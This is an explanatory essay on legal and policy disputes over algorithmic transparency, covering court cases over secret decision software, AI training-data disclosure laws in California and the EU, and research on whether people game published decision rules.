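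In September 2018 Civio asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and any other documents showing how BOSCO worked. The ministry objected that the code was a program and so not public information, that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that others could copy the program. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council rejected the security objection, which the ministry had barely argued, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. The ministry then handed over one document describing what BOSCO does and how, and another listing typical applicants and the program's response to each.

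Two lower courts thought this was enough. They accepted the intellectual property claim and added a more serious argument about security. An official had testified that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to reach connected databases. These held tax and social security records, and showed whether an applicant was disabled or a victim of gender violence. The courts also reasoned that a refusal is lawful if it complies with the regulations, whatever the software does, and that anyone wrongly refused can appeal.

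That last argument doesn't account for software errors, which arise when the code does something other than what the specification describes. Civio told the judges that BOSCO had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Widows who trust the program have no reason to appeal a wrongful refusal.

Civio won on 11 September 2025, almost seven years after its request. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the state to provide the source code in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The judges balanced intellectual property against the public's interest. They gave intellectual property little weight here because the state had written the program itself to determine people's entitlements and was not trying to sell it.

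They took the security risk seriously but did not regard it as decisive. An authority that expects outsiders to read its code has reason to write it more carefully, and those outsiders may find weaknesses that it can then fix. The same argument is often made for open-source software, though it is less reassuring for an old program that nobody has time to fix. Civio had offered to accept access to only the part that makes the decision if it lost on the full code, which would have revealed much less to an attacker.

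The Tribunal Supremo also described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. The Free Software Foundation Europe (2026) calls the judgment a concrete legal precedent in Spain. It is unclear whether the ministry has since handed over the code. Article 86 of the AI Act would probably not have helped Civio, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, and because the right in Article 86 belongs to the individuals affected.

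### Secret scores in American courts

Eric Loomis asked for much the same thing as CK, with far more at stake, and lost. Wisconsin prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

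Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because he could not challenge a score without seeing how it was calculated. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It noted that the score was based on his own answers and public records, which he could check, and that the sentencing judge had seen no more of the method than he had. It also accepted that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the report warned them of its limits, including the secrecy of its method.

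Loomis could check the inputs, but this was of limited use because he learned nothing about the weights. Similarly, the lender's applicant could confirm that she has one account without learning whether an account counts for ten points or two. It is also odd to treat the judge's ignorance as a point in favour of the procedure. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

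A year later, a federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously. The Houston school district rated teachers with a program from the software company SAS that used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. During the lawsuit, an expert for the teachers' union got much greater access to the code but could not reproduce the scores either.

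The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim in May 2017. The teachers could not verify their scores, so they could not guard against mistakes, and because the program compared teachers with one another, an error in one score could affect others. The judge reasoned that if a public agency wants to make employment decisions with an algorithm too secret for a fair procedure, it has to give up the policy, and the company can keep its secret. He did not order SAS to publish anything. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

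This solution avoids the balancing that the CJEU requires. It suits a public employer, which can evaluate teachers in other ways, and it gives vendors a commercial reason to make their products easier to check. It would help CK less, because she wanted a phone contract and a private company was free to refuse her one.

### Software as a witness

Crime laboratories use programs to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. Such a program estimates how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. California prosecutors used a result from one of these programs, TrueAllele, as evidence against Martell Chubbs, whom they accused of a murder committed in 1977. The trial judge excluded the result because the program's developer refused to hand over the source code. In 2015 an appeals court reversed that decision, because the developer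 had a trade secret privilege, a right to withhold the secret as evidence, and Chubbs had not shown that he needed the code to test the program.

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that the trade secret privilege should not exist in criminal trials. Trade secret law protects companies against competitors, whereas a defendant wants the code to defend himself. A judge can forbid his lawyers and experts to use it for anything else, as judges routinely do when two companies sue each other. Defendants already have to show that the evidence they demand is relevant. The privilege requires them to show that they need it too, which is often impossible because a defendant can hardly show that he needs to see a particular flaw in code he has never read.

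Developers reply that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that laboratories can test a program's accuracy on samples of known origin without reading its code. Some developers might also stop selling to crime laboratories. The risk of a leak is a reason for strict conditions on access, which Wexler's proposal allows. The argument for testing is stronger, since a test can reveal errors that nobody would notice in thousands of lines of code. But a test covers only the kinds of sample that someone thought to include.

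A New York case supports Wexler. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city's crime laboratory to give the defence the source code of its own DNA program, under a confidentiality order. The defence's expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations, a fact the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that its results were reliable. In 2017 the judge lifted the confidentiality order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code.

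In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a murder defendant's experts access to TrueAllele's code, again on condition that they keep it confidential. Chubbs had asked for the same program's code six years earlier but was not allowed to see it.

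## What AI developers must publish about their models

CK, Civio and Eric Loomis each asked for information and then had to go to court for it. Laws now require developers of large AI models to publish some information before anyone asks. This information concerns the model as a whole rather than a decision about one person, and competitors can read it too, so the laws have to specify in advance how much a developer may leave out.

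### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, so it does not cover the invented lender's scoring model. A developer must post documentation on its own website about the data it used to train the system, including a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to the court ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics:

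- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
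- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, which AI systems generate

The law has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer that wants to protect them has to rely on the term "high-level" and on the permission to give ranges. The list of twelve topics is not exhaustive, since the law introduces it with "including, but not limited to".

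The disclosure duty in California's AB 2013 covers free and paid systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models whose weights are public. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further, also counts as a developer. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

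### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the federal district court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

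Bonta replied that xAI had no right to sue because the state had not threatened it. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed. According to PPC Land (2026), he reasoned that xAI had only partly complied with the law, clearly wanted to disclose no more, and had received no promise that the state would not enforce the law against it. But to get a preliminary injunction, xAI also had to show that it would probably win, and on 4 March 2026 Bernal found that it had not shown this for any of its three claims.

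One of xAI's claims was that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, the same argument Monsanto made about its pesticide data. The claim can succeed only if the law would force xAI to reveal a trade secret. In a passage that Nathan and colleagues quote, Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", but he objected that xAI had written about the AI industry in general instead of its own data. In its complaint, xAI conceded that many companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter to competition. But it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Courts in that part of the country expect a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

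xAI may be able to repair this. Courts often let companies describe secrets in sealed filings, so it could be specific without informing its rivals. It also has a better argument than the invented lender would have. A rival that learns where the lender's loan records came from still cannot obtain them, but much of the data for a language model is on the open web, where any company can collect it. The choice of sources is then a large part of what there is to hide. On appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to gather. That is plausible for an unusual source that nobody else has thought of, and much less so for "publicly available internet data".

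The law reaches back to 2022, which may also help xAI. In Monsanto's case, a company that knew the disclosure terms in advance and still chose to sell its product had little ground to object. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, but xAI had released the first version of Grok in 2023, when it could not have known those terms. However, California had never promised xAI secrecy.

### Compelled speech

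The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI's second claim was that AB 2013 compels it to speak about how it builds Grok. The outcome of that claim depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law fits that interest tightly, which few laws do. If the law only regulates commercial speech, the state must show that it has a substantial interest and that the law directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

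Bernal chose the second test, known as *Central Hudson* after a 1980 Supreme Court case. He thought AB 2013 was probably a rule about commercial speech because it gives potential customers information about a product, even though it does not concern advertisements. He was tempted by a still more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but declined to apply it because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases of misleading advertising.

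xAI also argued that its trade secrets would be of no value to consumers. Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suppose no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of the training data. Someone might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. However, he added that evidence at a later stage might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could achieve its purpose with less. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but not a likelihood.

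xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" in its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list. xAI also asked whether it would have to report on systems licensed from others, but it had not alleged that it had any.

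### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. In its brief, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that California had asserted no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which the lower court itself had acknowledged is not enough. Bonta replied that facts which help people choose between products are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

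Others supported the state, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. In July it filed a brief in favour of a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), describes AI companies as gatekeepers of information about how their systems work. The institute's view is that transparency laws, although they compel speech, give people more information to use when they speak and make decisions.

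Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports that xAI compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the law call the training-data summary an "ingredient label". Both comparisons can be right, because Coca-Cola prints an ingredient label on every bottle and still keeps its formula secret, partly by listing "natural flavors" without naming them. The dispute is about how far a developer may use such general terms in its summary.

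Three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is a hard question for California because its list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether xAI should have temporary relief, so the constitutional claims will remain open whoever wins. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime.

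The reasoning could still affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify transparency laws already in force. If judges treat a factual report about a commercial AI model as fully protected speech, almost any law requiring such a report would have to pass strict scrutiny. But the Ninth Circuit can allow some disclosure requirements and block others. In a recent ruling on California's climate rules, summarised in Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

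### What the companies posted

Bernal's consumer, who wants to know about medical data, would learn nothing about it from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The document is about 260 words long and covers all of OpenAI's systems at once. It touches on nearly every one of the twelve topics:

- The sources are public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.
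- The amount is "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. (A token is a word or part of a word, or a comparable piece of an image or a recording.)
- Some of the data may be under copyright, and some may include personal information.
- OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021.

OpenAI does not name any datasets, websites or partners. The dates are also hard to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems that the law covers.

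According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Anthropic posted a longer and more structured document. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Anthropic said personal information enters its training data as a by-product of collecting public web pages, and that it uses technical measures to keep this information out of the model's answers. Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material. xAI's disclosure also names broad categories of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) concludes that the early postings by OpenAI and Anthropic stop well short of the details companies consider competitively sensitive.

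An illustrator who suspects that a company trained its model on her drawings would therefore learn that the company collected public images over a period of years, which she probably knew already. The law does not expressly entitle her to a searchable list of works. A business choosing between two chatbots would find nearly the same categories in both documents.

If short summaries like these satisfy AB 2013, xAI has little to fear for its trade secrets, but California will struggle to prove that the law helps consumers. If the law requires much more detail, the summaries could be useful, but xAI's fears become more reasonable. California has not said publicly how much detail is enough, and no court has ruled on whether any posting complies.

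### Three audiences in the European Union

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to divide the same kind of information among different documents for different audiences. These models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | How the law protects secrets |
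|---|---|---|
| The public | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training | An official template accepts ranges and general descriptions for some items |
| Companies that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, its architecture and number of parameters, its input and output formats, its licence, and the type and origin of the training data | The duty leaves trade secret protection in place |
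| The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Most of the above, plus training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, how the developer obtained and selected the data, computing power and energy use | Officials must keep the information confidential |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A competitor could learn much more from the reasons for the main design choices than from a list of languages, and only the authorities may ask for those reasons. Developers of free, open-source models must publish the summary, but they have to prepare the second and third sets of documents only if their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

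The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides a single form for the information that developers must disclose but need not make public. The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Developers that sign the transparency chapter agree to keep the form up to date and to give those companies their part of it, while authorities have to ask for theirs. OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency duties.

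The public summary has its own template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. The Commission therefore asked for more detail about some sources than others. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that developers must list the top 10% of the domain names from which they collected web data, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Developers need to name private third-party datasets that they did not license from rightsholders only if the public already knows about them.

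A requirement to list the top 10% of domains is much more specific than California's "sources or owners". A company that collected pages from ten million domains would have to list a million of them. A newspaper could use the list to check whether its pages were collected, but the owner of a small website outside the top 10% could not. A rival would learn which domains the company used most, but not how it filtered the pages or how often it used each of them in training, and those choices may be worth more than the list.

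### The template in practice

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. OpenAI completed the template for its new model a month later, in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's two documents show how much difference a detailed template makes.

| Subject | OpenAI's posting for California | OpenAI's summary for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All its systems | GPT-6 Astra and its later versions |
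| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" in total | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and of video |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages |
| Websites crawled | None | Categories, such as patent repositories and general-interest sites |
| Period of collection | From about 2018 | By crawling, from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
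| Synthetic data | Used | Partly produced with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| User data | Used | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |

OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can instruct it to stay away. Other entries are less informative than they look. "More than 10 trillion tokens" is the highest range on the form, and Meta had already passed 10 trillion with Llama 3 in 2024, so the answer barely distinguishes a leading model of 2026 from one two years older. The two starting dates differ by five years. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and does not explain how its crawling could have begun in 2013.

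The most important gap concerns the domain names. The template asks for the most relevant ones, but OpenAI gave categories instead. In August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, examined the summaries it could find and reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most providers mentioned datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, although each version contains different pages. Some wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether they did. AIAL also had trouble locating the summaries and found some only by accident.

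AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and another 46 models that should have one, according to AIAL's preliminary analysis. AIAL grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Every summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AIAL has graded so far got a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for xAI's Grok 4.5 got a C on both measures. The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the Act, and its researchers care particularly about copyright holders, so a consumer might rate the same documents differently.

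The highest grades went mostly to smaller developers that prioritize openness. The French company Pleias got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its model Apertus. These grades show that a developer can complete the template fully, but OpenAI might have more to lose by doing so, because developers that set out to use open data have fewer secrets in their sources and less reason to fear copyright lawsuits.

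Fear of lawsuits, rather than of competitors, could explain many of the gaps. A list of domains would help a newspaper's lawyers much more than it would help competitors. Trade secret law was not designed to protect a company against claims by the people whose work it used. AIAL noticed that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Developers that feared lawsuits would leave those sources out, but so would developers that only wanted to hide their sources from competitors. The AI Office could distinguish the two motives by asking to see the full list in confidence and requiring the developer to explain what a competitor could do with each part. According to AIAL, the Office is already investigating whether the summaries comply, and developers that broke the rules risk fines.

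The European rules are also relevant to xAI's case in California. Information that xAI publishes in Europe is no longer secret anywhere, so broader disclosure requirements from the AI Office would leave fewer trade secrets for California to take.

### Redacting a safety report

Some information in safety documents would be dangerous to publish even if it had no value to a competitor, such as a full account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, therefore includes an explicit rule for withholding information, which AB 2013 lacks.

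SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks, and a report on each new model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

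Under SB 53, a reader can at least see that something is missing and why. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company left a source out of its training-data summary because the source was secret, embarrassing or unimportant. But SB 53 lets the developer make the first decision about what counts as a trade secret, an arrangement the CJEU rejected for credit agencies. It also doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted text to the state, which would have to demand it. And because the developer writes the framework itself, it can avoid having to justify a redaction by describing a procedure vaguely.

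New York's legislature went further in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. Developers could have redacted the published safety protocol to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but on request they would have had to show state officials a copy with only the redactions required by federal law, so that the state could check the others. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to publish anything under it.

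### Measuring what developers disclose

Researchers began comparing developers' openness before any of these duties applied. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The researchers based the scores on public information and invited each company to dispute its results. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports instead. Fourteen did, and some disclosed information they had never published before.

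The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, which could lower a company's score even if its disclosures had not changed. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and newcomers that disclose little lower the average. Scores within 2025 can be compared because the index used the same indicators for every company. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release.

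The researchers published these scores in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect and eight months before the AI Office could enforce the EU's template. The scores therefore mostly measure what companies chose to disclose. IBM's score is strong evidence that a commercial developer can be this open, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not depend on having the most capable model. Training details may be more valuable as secrets to a company that depends on having the most capable model.

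## Whether published rules will be gamed

A developer that publishes a list of its training data worries about rivals and copyright lawyers, but a lender that publishes its scorecard also has to worry that applicants will game it. The refused applicant's letter told her that a second account or a higher income would have earned her the ten points she lacked. She could now open another account or raise her income, but the lender has reason to welcome only the higher income.

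### Three ways to gain ten points

If she earns $20,000 more, she gains ten points and also becomes more likely to repay. This is improvement, since the lender wanted to know whether she would repay.

If she opens a second account, she gains the same ten points but has no more money than before. In the lender's records, people with two accounts repaid more often, perhaps because they had managed money for longer. An account she opens on Monday so she can apply on Friday doesn't show that experience. If she would have defaulted before, she will still default, but the lender now approves her because she has gamed its rules.

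But suppose she would have repaid all along. She has paid her rent on time for ten years, but the scorecard has no entry for rent. Then the refusal was a mistake, and the second account corrects it. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction, and reserve "gaming" for cases where a correct refusal becomes a wrong approval.

She does the same thing in both cases. If the lender publishes its scorecard and sees a rush of new accounts, it can't tell from the rush alone whether people are gaming the rule or correcting its errors. It has to wait to see how many default. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a decision-maker with a moderately accurate system to explain why gaming is more likely than error correction before anyone accepts gaming as a reason for secrecy. They also suspect that some organisations don't want people to improve either. An agency that has to do extra work for every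 successful applicant may prefer that fewer people find out how to qualify.

### Four conditions for harmful gaming

According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change in ways that improve their chances.
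3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. The change improves their score without making them more eligible or showing more accurately how eligible they are.

The test applies to each piece of information separately. On the lender's scorecard, the points for accounts meet all four conditions. Income fails the fourth, at least if the applicant really earns it. She could lie about it, but she could probably guess without the scorecard that a higher figure would help, and the lender can ask for payslips. She can't undo past late payments, and she can avoid new ones only by paying on time, which is what the lender wants. She also can't change what the score predicts, which data the lender trained it on or how often it is wrong. The lender could publish all of this and show the points for accounts only to a regulator.

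Tax audits are a much better case for secrecy. Suppose a tax office audits everyone whose deductions exceed 30% of income. This is an imperfect proxy for cheating, since honest people can have large deductions and cheats small ones. A cheat who knows the threshold can stop at 29%, which costs him little and makes him no more honest. The office could still publish how often it audits each income group and how often it finds a problem, since those figures wouldn't help a taxpayer much in avoiding an audit.

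Fraud detection resembles tax audits, except that many of the people trying to evade it are professionals who will test it repeatedly. If a bank announces that it blocks foreign card payments above $500, a thief will spend $499. An honest traveller could use the announcement to avoid a mistaken block, but she could also call the bank.

Whether applicants can game a published hiring rule depends on the proxy it uses. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants employees who are devoted to community service and looks for volunteer work on their CVs. If ten hours are enough, anyone can put them in, and people do so for many reasons other than devotion. If the charity asks for ten hours a week over five years, or about 2,600 hours, hardly anyone will do it just to get the job. They conclude that what makes a proxy accurate usually also makes it hard to fake. They allow for exceptions.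 If only members of a gang use a certain house, a visit to it is excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

They also argue that gaming hardly matters when a proxy is poor, because it may correct as many of the system's errors as it adds. This seems hasty when the thing being predicted is rare. Suppose one taxpayer in twenty cheats, and one in four of the tax office's audits catches a cheat. The audit rule is wrong three times out of four, but it still catches cheats five times as often as random selection would, and publishing the rule could destroy that advantage.

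An applicant who reads the 10,601 weights of the lender's neural network won't know what to change, and Cofone and Strandburg count this kind of complexity as an obstacle to gaming. But anyone with the weights can run the network on thousands of invented applicants and look for the easiest change that leads to approval. A website could sell that service to applicants who know nothing about neural networks.

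### The cost of a higher cut-off

Computer scientists call the study of this problem strategic classification. Much of the work builds on a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, whose model Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, set out as a game. The lender moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A person with features *x* can change them to *x′* at a cost *c(x, x′)*. She chooses the *x′* that maximises

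*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*

Approval is worth 2 more to her than refusal, so if the lender would refuse her as she is, she makes the cheapest change that gets her approved, provided it costs less than 2. Otherwise she changes nothing. The lender foresees this and chooses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes once everyone has responded. Changing her features never affects whether she would repay, so this basic model leaves out improvement.

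Suppose anyone can buy points to raise their score, and that buying up to ten is worth the price but buying more is not. Suppose also that a person's true score, before any purchase, predicts repayment perfectly: everyone with 50 or more repays and everyone below 50 defaults. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, people with true scores from 40 to just under 50 buy enough points to reach it, and the lender approves a large group who will default.

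The lender can solve its problem by raising the cut-off to 60. Someone with a true score of 50 buys ten points and gets the loan. Someone with 49 could reach only 59, so doesn't try. The lender again approves exactly the people who will repay. But someone with a true score of 50 now has to pay for ten points, and someone with 55 for five, to get a loan they already deserved. This cost to qualified people is called the social burden, and Ghalme and colleagues credit Milli and colleagues (2019) with studying how it trades off against accuracy.

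The higher cut-off doesn't reduce the amount that people waste on points, either. If true scores are evenly spread, people between 40 and 50 bought an average of five points each under the old cut-off, and people between 50 and 60 buy the same average under the new one. The buyers are now people who would repay instead of people who would default. A lender that looks only at its own error rate will miss this waste and think it has fixed the problem.

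Manipulating a score may be harder for some groups than for others, an issue that Ghalme and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues (2019) with raising. If one group can raise its scores by ten points and another by only four, no single cut-off judges both groups correctly. With a cut-off of 60, the lender judges the first group correctly but refuses everyone in the second with a true score between 50 and 56, all of whom would have repaid. With a cut-off of 54, it judges the second group correctly but approves people in the first with true scores as low as 44.

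In this example, secrecy seems to solve the problem. If nobody knew what earned points, nobody would buy any, and the lender could leave its cut-off at 50 without making mistakes or burdening anyone.

### Applicants who have to guess

People do try to work out secret credit-scoring formulas. A German project, OpenSCHUFA, collected credit data from volunteers to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, note that FICO keeps its exact formula secret partly to prevent gaming. Yet Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Some of the advice on these sites is presumably wrong, and wrong guesses are a problem for the lender as well as the applicants.

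Ghalme and colleagues studied a lender that prepares for gaming but keeps its rule secret. In the example, this lender expects people to buy up to ten points, so it sets the cut-off at 60 without announcing it. Applicants estimate the cut-off from their friends' applications and their outcomes, then respond to that estimate instead of the real rule. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the price is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

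Suppose all the applicants believe that the cut-off is 59 when it is actually 60. Those with true scores between 50 and 59 buy just enough points to reach 59, and those between 59 and 60 buy none because they think they already qualify. The lender refuses all of them, though all would have repaid. A one-point error has lost the lender every good customer in a ten-point band, because people buy only the points they think they need and so cluster where a small error matters most.

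An error in the other direction does less damage to the lender. If applicants believe the cut-off is 62, people with true scores between 50 and 52 give up because they think they can't reach it. The others buy more points than they need but still get their loans.

Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price of opacity is positive if secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes would have got the loan under the published rule but is refused under the secret one. Suppose this happens to 12% of applicants, and the published rule misclassifies 5%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be people whom the published rule wrongly approved, so secrecy corrects at most 5 points of error. The other 7 or more are people who would have repaid, and refusing them adds at least 7 points of error.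 The lender's error rate therefore rises by at least 2 percentage points.

They then tested this on 20,222 records from Prosper, an American platform for loans between individuals. They trained a rule on six features that borrowers could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and calculated how applicants would respond after seeing different numbers of past decisions. When applicants had seen only a few, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than anyone hears about from friends.

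When applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the secret one. Prosper's data also showed who was connected to whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could follow individuals. One woman would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. But the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused. People with few connections generally fared worse. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which groups that learn only from people like themselves gain unequal knowledge of a secret rule and so receive unfair decisions.

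These results are a serious objection to the idea that a company can prepare for gaming and then add secrecy as a second layer of protection, but they don't show that secrecy always backfires. Ghalme and colleagues note that the price of opacity can be negative, and a lender that knew what its applicants believed could design its rule around those beliefs. The researchers also calculated the applicants' responses instead of observing them, and assumed that people respond rationally to whatever they have seen. The rule was meant to predict Prosper's own risk scores, not whether borrowers repaid.

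### When an employer gains by publishing

Wang and colleagues asked whether a company might still gain by revealing the secret part of a rule if people could never discover it on their own. This assumption makes publication harder to justify.

In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage and wants to hire only talented applicants, but can't recognise talent directly. It relies on two features instead. The causal feature makes people more productive, and talented people can acquire it more easily than others. The other feature is only correlated with talent. It has no effect on productivity, and anyone can imitate it with almost no effort. Applicants already know what the causal feature is, but they learn what the correlated one is only if the employer publishes its algorithm.

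Suppose the causal feature is programming practice, and good programmers happen to send their CVs in an unusual file format. While the algorithm is secret, the format helps the employer recognise good programmers, so they can get hired without much extra practice. Once the algorithm is published, everyone uses the format, and the employer can no longer use it to identify good programmers. Good programmers then have to practise more to stand out.

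The outcome depends on how much easier practice is for the good programmers. If it is much easier, only they practise, and the employer can tell the two groups apart by their skill alone. If it is only slightly easier, everyone practises, so the employer can't tell the groups apart and hires from both. The employer is still better off if practice has made both groups productive enough.

The employer may even gain more from publishing when the file format is a good predictor, because the better it predicts, the less reason good programmers have to practise while it is secret.

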